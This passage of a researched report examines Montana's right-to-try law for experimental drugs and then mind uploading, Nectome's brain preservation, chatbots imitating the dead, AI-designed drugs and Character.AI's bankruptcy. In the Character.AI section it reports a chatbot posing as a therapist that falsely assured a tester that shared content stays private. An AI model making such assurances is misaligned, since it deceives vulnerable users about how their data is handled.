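Each clinic must set aside 2% of its net annual profit for Montana residents, either by treating some of them free or by contributing to a state account that subsidises health insurance for people on low and middle incomes. The sums may be small. A clinic that charged 100 patients $50,000 each and kept a fifth of that as profit would owe $20,000, less than half the price of one treatment. A clinic would owe nothing if the drug's maker charged it so much that it made no profit. Poorer residents would probably benefit more from the insurance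 subsidy than from free experimental drugs, because insurance pays for treatments that are known to work.

### Safety reports and the first approval

Clinics must report serious harm to the state within five days. The clinic's own medical director decides which harms are serious, though deaths, hospital stays and lasting disability plainly count. The review board must also publish a summary at least once a year, covering the number of treatments it approved, the serious harms and the patients' outcomes. The department added outcomes to this list after a commenter suggested it. A separate annual report goes to the state. The state also inspects each new clinic within six months of opening.

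These rules are stricter than those most of the clinics in earlier sections faced. A Montana clinic needs a licensed medical director, a recent examination of each patient and an agreement with a hospital to take emergencies, unlike the injection booth at the Las Vegas longevity festival. Reporting still depends on honesty, as the unreported illnesses in Japan show.

The first board had two applications by the end of July, for drugs to treat hearing loss and peripheral neuropathy, a painful nerve condition. On 8 September, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) announced the first approval. Hamzelou had reported in July that the first clinic would probably open around the end of the year, and none is known to have opened by early December, so Montana's legal market has not yet produced results.

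### Arguments for legal access

Supporters of Montana's approach argue that adults have a right to take risks with their own bodies, that people die while waiting for approval, that Montana is safer than the places where people now go for treatment, and that treating patients there will produce useful data.

The claim about personal freedom has the widest appeal. The state lets adults climb mountains and refuse chemotherapy. Critics object that climbers know roughly how dangerous a mountain is, whereas buyers of an early-stage drug depend on the seller for nearly all their information about it. Supporters can reply that people can consent to an unknown risk if someone tells them plainly that it is unknown. That seems right, but it supports the plain-language forms and advertising standards that Montana rejected.

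Delaying a drug that works certainly leads to deaths, but nobody knows in advance which drugs work. According to Gizmodo, about 90% of drugs that reach clinical trials fail. The drugs available at Montana's clinics should do somewhat better because they have already passed Phase I. If half of all drugs fail at that stage, about one in five of the rest will eventually be approved. Even an approved drug often helps only some of the people who take it. If it helps 30% of them, a patient who takes a drug that has only passed Phase I has a 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, chance of benefiting.

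Whether early access adds more years of life than it takes away depends heavily on how much the failed drugs harm patients. Suppose ten drugs are each taken by 1,000 dying patients. Two of the drugs work, and each adds a year of life for 300 of its users, for a total gain of 600 years. If the other eight shorten their users' lives by an average of one month, the loss is about 667 years, slightly more than the gain. If the average loss is only half a month, the group has a net gain of about 267 years. Either result is plausible, and a review board will rarely have enough evidence to tell which applies.

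Selling a drug to a few people in Montana also does little for everyone else waiting for it. Most people who die during a long approval process could not have afforded the drug or made the trip. Their deaths are a better reason to make trials faster and cheaper than to allow private sales.

Kaeberlein sees Montana as a possible "middle ground" between the FDA and what he calls the "Wild West" of longevity medicine. One supporter quoted by Gizmodo said that a millionaire getting an experimental gene therapy would be better off in Montana than in Honduras. This is probably true if the treatment is the same, because a patient who reacted badly in Montana would be near a hospital that had agreed to help, and the state would hear about the reaction.

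The comparison leaves out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Suppose serious injuries affect 1% of customers offshore and 0.2% in Montana. If 100 people switch to Montana, there will be 0.8 fewer injuries on average. If the new clinics also attract 1,000 people who would never have gone abroad, that will add two injuries on average. Some offshore customers won't switch because the treatment they want has not completed Phase I, so no Montana clinic can offer it.

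Under the current rules, the promise of data is the weakest of the four claims. Clinics must record what happens to their patients, which could reveal a common side effect that Phase I missed. But they do not need a comparison group, so they will have trouble showing that a treatment worked. The department declined to make clinics choose their measures of success in advance, saying that the clinics were distinct from clinical trials. It also declined a request to make them coordinate with companies testing the same drug under FDA supervision.

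Supporters could correctly answer that uncontrolled records are better than the testimonials offshore clinics produce. But Montana could learn far more from these records at little cost. If a clinic had 200 patients and enough of a drug to treat 100 in the first six months, it could choose by lottery who went first and compare the two groups at the end of that period. Everyone would still get the treatment. The patients would know which group they were in, so the comparison would measure survival better than pain.

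### Prices and incentives

Under expanded access, a company may charge only for costs such as making and transporting the drug and monitoring its use, and must justify the price to the FDA, but in Montana it may charge whatever people will pay. WinSanTor applied with its neuropathy drug, and its head, Stanley Kim, says he plans to sell at cost. Thomas Joudinaud, who runs the French company Ceres Brain Therapeutics, told MIT Technology Review that he would prefer a market price and hinted that it could be high. New drugs for rare diseases have recently had a median price of $218,872, enough to cover the fees for 17 reviews.

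Kaeberlein thinks profit is necessary because companies have shown little interest in supplying drugs at cost. The fact that few have used the federal Act gives his view some support. But a company that is already selling its product has less reason to find out whether it works, as with Terumo's heart sheets in Japan, and Terumo at least had to collect data.

Trials may also struggle to recruit. A neuropathy patient who can buy a drug in Montana has little reason to enter a trial with an even chance of getting a placebo. Kim intends to continue his company's Phase II trials, but he also expects many of the about 15,000 patients who receive his newsletter to travel to Montana. Those who go may be the most determined patients, and therefore the most likely to have volunteered for a trial.

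This danger is limited as long as the Montana market is small. FDA approval lets a company sell its drug nationwide and usually leads insurers to cover it, which is worth far more than a few hundred private sales. A company with a promising drug should therefore still want to finish its trials. The incentive to stop is greatest for a company that suspects its drug will fail.

### The conflict with federal law

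Like Florida, Montana can remove only its own penalties for selling an unapproved treatment. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says the state may be testing the limits of the FDA's traditional role as gatekeeper. The federal Right to Try Act protects sales to some patients with life-threatening conditions, but not to healthy people buying longevity drugs. Two decades of state laws on laetrile never made it legal to ship the drug across state lines.

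Anzinger's colleague Stephen Martin and others have asked the FDA to assure companies that they will not suffer later for taking part. The agency only restated the federal Act, and told MIT Technology Review that it does not comment on state legislation. Chris Robertson, a health law specialist at Boston University, warns that even a favorable answer might not hold under a new president. Duane Morris, another law firm, says shareholders could sue if a failed treatment in Montana delayed a drug's federal approval and lowered the company's value.

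Joudinaud is staying out of Montana for now because he fears an accident there would damage his company's standing with the FDA. Gorski expects large, reputable firms to be cautious for the same reason, and smaller ones to find the profits tempting. This could leave patients with a poor selection of drugs, because companies that expect FDA approval have much more to lose from a death in Montana than those that have given up on it.

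### Dying patients and healthy customers

Legal access is easiest to defend for someone who is dying, has no accepted treatment left and cannot join a trial. But a patient who starts an experimental treatment intended as a cure may lose eligibility for hospice care until the treatment ends.

Montana's law adds less for this group than its supporters suggest, because expanded access and the federal Act already cover most of them. The law could still help if higher prices persuade companies to supply drugs they now withhold. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, thinks no legitimate manufacturer should fear the FDA's process, which also ensures that patients contribute to knowledge about the drug. For a dying patient whose doctor can find a willing company, expanded access looks like the better option because the price is lower and an ethics committee reviews the plan.

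People with painful or disabling but nonfatal conditions have the most to gain from Montana's law. Kim says he regularly hears from people with neuropathy who are desperate for his drug, some of them suicidal. They may not qualify under the federal Act, which requires a life-threatening condition. But many of them have decades left to live, so taking a drug tested on a few dozen people is a serious risk.

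The evidence that Montana requires is far too thin for healthy customers. If a longevity drug kills one user in 100, a ten-person Phase I trial would probably miss the risk. By the earlier calculation of expected years, someone with thirty years left would lose about 110 days on average by taking the drug. If it has a one in ten chance of working, it would have to add three years of life when it works to offset that loss.

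To be reasonably confident that a drug kills fewer than one user in 1,000, investigators would need to give it to about 3,000 people without a death. Montana's review board could insist on evidence closer to that standard before approving a treatment for healthy people, since the rules require it to weigh risks against benefits. Bogner has said that he wants the law to focus more on preventive medicine, but Anzinger was surprised to find that much of the early interest came from companies working on cancer and diseases of the nervous system. The board may therefore have some time before it has to decide how much evidence to require for treatments given to healthy people.

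## Mind uploading and AI longevity claims

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's brain structure into a computer that would then run as that person. Nobody has tried it or yet knows how to do it, but dying people can already pay a company to preserve their brains in the hope that someone will work it out. By contrast, a Montana clinic cannot sell a drug until researchers have tried it on at least a few people.

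Brain preservation is easy to confuse with two products that depend on AI. Some companies use a dead person's messages and recordings to make a chatbot that imitates them. These chatbots may comfort the family, but they do nothing for the person who died. Clinics and supplement sellers also offer living customers treatments that they describe as designed or personalised by AI. These treatments are much like the injections and pills in earlier sections, and the AI label is no evidence that they work.

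### What an upload would require

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to behave like a particular brain, from an emulation, which has to behave that way for the same reasons because it reproduces the brain's inner workings at some chosen level of detail. An upload that continued someone's life would presumably have to be an emulation.

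To upload a mind, researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death, they would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They would trace each neuron through the pictures to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. They would then turn the connectome into a computer model, use the recordings to set how each neuron responds, and connect the model to a real or simulated body.

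A preserved brain can supply the wiring but not recordings of neural activity, because nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain. Engineers would have to infer each neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, though they hope to learn the rules for doing this from small animals, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity.

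Mapping a whole human brain would also take an enormous amount of work. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one brain for $1 million, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron to about a thousandth of a cent.

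### How far emulation had come by late 2026

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand. At that rate, checking a human brain would take about 23 million person-years. AI is already reducing the work per neuron, but human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's.

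Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a female fly's connectome, the map of its neural wiring, to build a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, which they connected to a simulated body. Without being trained to find food, the network steered the body around walls to 95% of 32 odour sources. This depended on both the particular wiring and feedback from the senses. The simulated fly reached 18% of the sources when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off.

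The model also had errors. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the cells in a region used for learning respond to an odour, but 68% did in the model until the researchers cut one class of connections to 15% of their original strength. One type of neuron excited cells that it should have inhibited, because software had misidentified the chemical the neuron releases. The researchers could spot these mistakes because they knew how flies work. A similar mistake in a model of a human brain might change the person's character, and nobody might be able to tell.

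The experiment did not test whether a brain map retains what an individual has learned, which is what a buyer of uploading most needs to know. Minnick and colleagues taught their model to avoid an odour after building it. As a better test, a commenter on a post by the founder of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, suggested teaching a living fly something difficult, mapping its brain and seeing whether the emulation can do it.

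Size is no longer the main obstacle to mind uploading. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores. They built the network from brain scans that cannot show individual connections, and the software generates connections as it runs, so the network is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

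Researchers disagree on how long the rest will take. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) predicts a rough digital mouse brain within five years and a working human one in about twenty. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) does not predict a fully functional whole-brain model within a decade. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect brain data for five years and train a model on them, and reports doubts about the plan's feasibility. AI could well bring these dates forward, but a general model of the human brain would still not be an upload of a particular person.

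### Nectome

Aurelia Song and Michael McCanna, who both studied at MIT, founded Nectome in about 2016. Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy had developed a way to pump glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels. The chemical binds proteins together within seconds and stops decay. They then added an antifreeze so that the brain could go into cold storage. The method won prizes for preserving the connections between neurons in a rabbit's brain and later a pig's. It also kills the cells, so nobody can restart the brain just by warming it.

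In 2018 Nectome's founders planned to sedate terminally ill clients, connect them to a heart-lung machine and inject preservative chemicals while the clients were still alive, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They described the process as "100 percent fatal". *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that people had already paid more than $200,000 in deposits. Fortune's *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (2018) quoted Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, as saying he assumed his brain would be uploaded. It also quoted a neuroscientist who called the idea an "abjectly false hope".

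Nectome lost its link to MIT because of the publicity. The neuroscientist Edward Boyden had been working with the company there on a federal grant. Quartz reported that MIT announced on 2 April 2018 that it would end the contract. The MIT Media Lab cited the science behind the company's commercial plans and some of its public statements. MIT thought neuroscience was not advanced enough to determine whether any method preserves everything that memory depends on. Nectome's founder later said in *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption* (Begley, 2019) that only 30 "early supporters" had paid $10,000, and that the company had promised them nothing.

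Nectome returned to the market in 2026 with a different plan. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026) explains that the procedure now begins after legal death but must start within 12 minutes, so the client has to use medical assistance in dying. The company stores the whole body at −32°C, which an ordinary industrial freezer can maintain. Song acknowledges that nobody can yet revive anyone, but says the company has evidence that it preserves all the information needed.

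That claim goes further than the evidence. A commenter pointed out that the latest experiment involved five pigs, and that the first two attempts failed because the team had put a tube in the wrong place. The images from the other three are good evidence that the method can preserve fine structure, but not that preserving it is enough. The pigs were also young and healthy and died quickly, whereas a client in Oregon drinks the drugs and may take most of an hour to die.

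In *Nectome*, AI safety researcher Harms describes visiting the company in March 2026. Harms wants Nectome to succeed but acknowledges that it had not yet preserved a human client and that its first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. The company started the year with about $750,000, enough for about eight months without new income at its spending rate of $1 million to $1.2 million a year.

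Nectome's normal price was $250,000. Until the end of April, buyers could pay $100,000 for a preservation or $20,000 for a transferable discount card. The card takes 10% off the price at once and another 9% each year, so the preservation is free after ten years. Harms bought two cards. Card buyers are in effect lending money to a company with a few months' cash, and they get nothing back if it closes or they die suddenly. A rival in Oregon, Sparks Brain Preservation, had preserved 21 people by then. Its *Services* page lists $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body.

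### Choosing when to die

Unlike conventional cryonics customers, Nectome's clients have to choose a date to die, so the remaining life they give up (L in the inequality p × G > q × L) is not zero. Suppose a client would have lived another three months and hopes to gain fifty years. Since preservation requires death, q is 1, and the gamble raises life expectancy only if the chance of success is above 0.25 ÷ 50, or 0.5%. Nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or one in a million. People who would have chosen assisted dying anyway lose only money by adding preservation.

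Oregon's rules limit the potential loss. Two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient must normally ask twice, at least 15 days apart, and also submit a written request. But doctors' forecasts are often wrong, and Harms mentions that patients could "shop around for pessimistic doctors". Hoodline (2026) reports that ethicists worry linking a commercial service to assisted dying could make consent harder to judge. A client who has already paid $100,000 and knows that an unplanned death would make preservation impossible has a reason to die early, and a company that needs customers has a reason to favor early deaths.

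### Would the copy be the same person?

A buyer of brain preservation is dead before anyone can see the result. If the brain has been chemically fixed, an independent laboratory could examine a small sample under an electron microscope and tell the family whether the connections between neurons had survived. This would catch a botched procedure but would not show whether revival was possible. Conventional cryonics providers usually don't offer such a check.

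Even a working upload would not prove that the buyer had survived. It would remember the buyer's childhood and say that it was the buyer, because the buyer's brain would have said so. A machine that felt nothing might say the same. Live Science reported MIT's point that scientists have no way to measure consciousness. Song suggests that clients could ask Nectome to wait until 1,000 other people have been uploaded and liked it. That would be a sensible safeguard against a buggy emulation, but a copy that was a new person with the original person's memories would also report liking it.

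Supporters of uploading usually hold that a person survives as long as their memories, character and intentions continue. Most people accept that a patient whose brain shows no electrical activity during heart surgery wakes up as the same person. The body also replaces much of its material over a lifetime. Supporters argue that if neither an interruption nor new material ends a life, moving the same pattern to a computer need not end it either.

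The best objection is that a company could run the same scan on two computers. Each copy would remember being the buyer, but they would be separate people who could disagree and lead different lives, so they could not both be the buyer. Choosing one would be arbitrary. And if a single copy would have been the buyer, then the buyer's survival depends on whether a technician starts a second machine. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that the copies could not both be the same person as the original, but thought that identity was not what mattered. On his view, having two such successors is about as good as ordinary survival.

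In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% thought it would be survival. No experiment could show which side is right, so a buyer who gives survival one chance in three should cut any estimate of success by two thirds. Someone who mainly wants their projects and affections to continue has less reason to care whether emulation counts as survival.

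### Chatbots that imitate the dead

After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on thousands of his text messages. Some of his friends found that talking to it helped them grieve. Companies now sell similar services, and some invite living people to record material for an imitation of themselves.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain why a language model trained on someone's diary is not an upload of that person. The model learns how the person wrote and what they thought about familiar subjects. If a relative asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a plausible memory. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

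By a rough calculation, a person's writing contains far less data than a description of their brain would. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for fifty years produces about 18 million words, or roughly 100 megabytes of text. If each of the 100 trillion connections in a brain took one byte to describe, the description would take up 100 terabytes, a million times as much. Many of those connections may have nothing to do with character, but more computing power cannot recover a private memory that left no trace in the text.

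Customers can judge whether an AI imitation of a person sounds right, so as a source of comfort it is not purely a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. The problem arises if a company sells it as a way to live on, because a more convincing imitation makes that claim easier to believe, even though it sounds like the person only because developers trained it to.

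### What AI leaders promise and what trials show

AI company leaders have made some of the boldest statements about longer life. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Amodei listed a "doubling of the human lifespan", perhaps to 150, among the possible results. The five to ten years begin when much more powerful AI arrives, a condition that an advertiser could easily leave out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease was "within reach", "maybe within the next decade or so".

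Both know a great deal about AI, and both run companies that benefit from optimism about it. Amodei argues that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, so doubling it again would fit the trend. Much of the earlier gain, as he says, came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Repeating it among adults would be very different, because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore add roughly eight years of life. Adding 75 years that way would take more than nine halvings, cutting the risk at every age by a factor of over 600. Curing diseases one at a time would not be enough. Researchers would almost certainly have to slow or reverse ageing itself, which AI might help them do.

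AI-designed drugs have had some success in trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. In a trial published in 2025, investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helped patients live longer.

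Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs in 2024 and found that 80 to 90% had passed Phase I, which is better than usual. Of the very few that had reached Phase II, only about 40% had passed, roughly the normal rate. This suggests that AI was already good at designing molecules that people could tolerate, but not yet clearly better than older methods at picking ones that treat the disease. Newer AI may do better, but customers still need trial results, however a drug was designed.

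"Personalised by AI" is a weaker claim than "designed by AI". It may mean only that software read a customer's blood tests and picked some supplements. Personalised plans can be tested even though every customer gets a different one. A company could randomly assign half its customers to the AI's plan and half to a standard one, then compare their health. A doctor at the Las Vegas longevity festival also used AI to defend his peptides, relying on a report it had written.

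### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An upload, or an imitation of a dead person, would be a file on a company's computers. The sale of Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, is an early example of what can happen to intimate data when the company holding it fails. Its parent filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state officials say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors.

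Many users had reason to think that their conversations were private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and said that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The company's privacy policy offered less protection, and the company relied on it to argue that it could transfer the data (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and dozens of states asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

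The first bidder for Character.AI's platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company one day old. The judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI said on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. User data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chats, but under-18s' accounts would not. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

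If the court approves, adult users will keep what they had, but they had no say in who would hold it next. Smirks and Pangs offered about $1.50 for each American account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models.

Character.AI's data attracted competing bidders, and an uploaded person could also be valuable, since an owner could copy them and put them to work. The main risk would therefore be exploitation, whereas the main risk to a stored brain is neglect, because it is mostly a cost to whoever keeps it. At Chatsworth, bodies thawed because nobody would pay to look after them. Nectome already asks clients whether they would rather be cremated than leave its control.

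### What the earlier cases predict

Products that require the buyer to die first will probably stay rare. Cryonics providers recruited few people in sixty years, and Harms estimates that fewer than 50 people a year enter storage worldwide. Song, however, expects Nectome alone to reach thousands a year within a few years. Nectome's procedure may appeal to families because it allows an open-casket funeral, but buyers get only hope while they are alive, and they must plan their deaths. Fewer than 500 people a year will probably choose any form of brain or body preservation by 2031. More than 1,000 in a single year would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

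Of the products sold to extend life, injections marketed with an AI label will probably spread fastest. Clinics already have customers and injection equipment, and adding "AI" to an advertisement costs almost nothing. Customers can also feel something, or expect to, within days. The number of American stem-cell businesses quadrupled in five years under similar conditions. Researchers could test this prediction by searching clinics' websites today and again in 2031. The prediction would be wrong if AI-labelled injections barely grew, or if AI-labelled pills grew much faster. The latter is quite possible, because pills are cheaper and don't require a clinic.

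Real breakthroughs in AI should make both true and false claims more believable, much as thyroid extract lent credibility to other gland extracts and bone marrow transplants lent it to stem-cell clinics. Something similar has begun with uploading. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company Song helped found, promoted a simulated fly as a brain running a body. Commenters on *Less Dead* objected that the walking movements came from existing software, and Song called the simulation a "partial upload". Song also expects that impressive uploading results within a decade will persuade many more people to consider preservation.

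The effect should be strongest between the announcement of a breakthrough and the arrival of a treatment that people can buy. Once doctors could prescribe testosterone, monkey glands lost most of their appeal. The prediction would be wrong if sellers' advertising and sales did not rise after a famous result, or if they fell before an effective product was available.

Some custodians will probably fail, and customers will have little control over what happens next. Character.AI lasted about five years, while an upload might need a custodian for centuries. However, when the storage company CryoSpan shut down in 2002, other cryonics organisations took in the people it had stored. If most custodians that fail in the next few decades transfer the people or uploads in their care intact, on the terms the customers agreed to, this worry will have been exaggerated.

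### Which rules would apply

Advertising law fits mind uploading and AI longevity products best because it does not require a regulator to decide what an upload is. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a company for evidence that its procedure preserves memory or that its AI improves health. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases involving deceptive uses of AI, so marketing a product as AI does not exempt a company from enforcement. A vague promise about the distant future is harder to challenge than a false claim about what a company can do now.

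The FDA's powers depend on whether the customer is alive. An injection sold to slow ageing is a drug whether a person or an AI designed it, and software that diagnoses disease or chooses treatment can count as a medical device, though general wellness apps are largely exempt. Preservation after legal death seems to fall outside the agency's usual role, so Oregon's assisted-dying law is the main protection for Nectome's clients. That law covers the doctors, the waiting period and the drugs, but not the quality of the preservation. The state could require the two doctors to have no financial link to the preservation company, and require the company to give a full refund to clients who change their minds.

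Data law leaves a larger gap because privacy rights generally belong to living people, and the European Union's main data law does not cover the dead. If a company holds a dead person's brain or messages, their protection would therefore depend mostly on the person's contract and heirs. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of customers' personal data that would break the company's privacy policy, but a company can write a policy that allows a sale, as Character.AI said it had.

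People who pay in advance also risk losing money if the company goes bankrupt. Under US law, a customer who has paid for a service but not received it has priority for only about $3,800 of the payment. The holder of a $20,000 discount card would have to compete with other unsecured creditors for the rest. A company could largely solve this by keeping prepayments in a separate trust until it performs the procedure, but Nectome could not then use the money to stay open.
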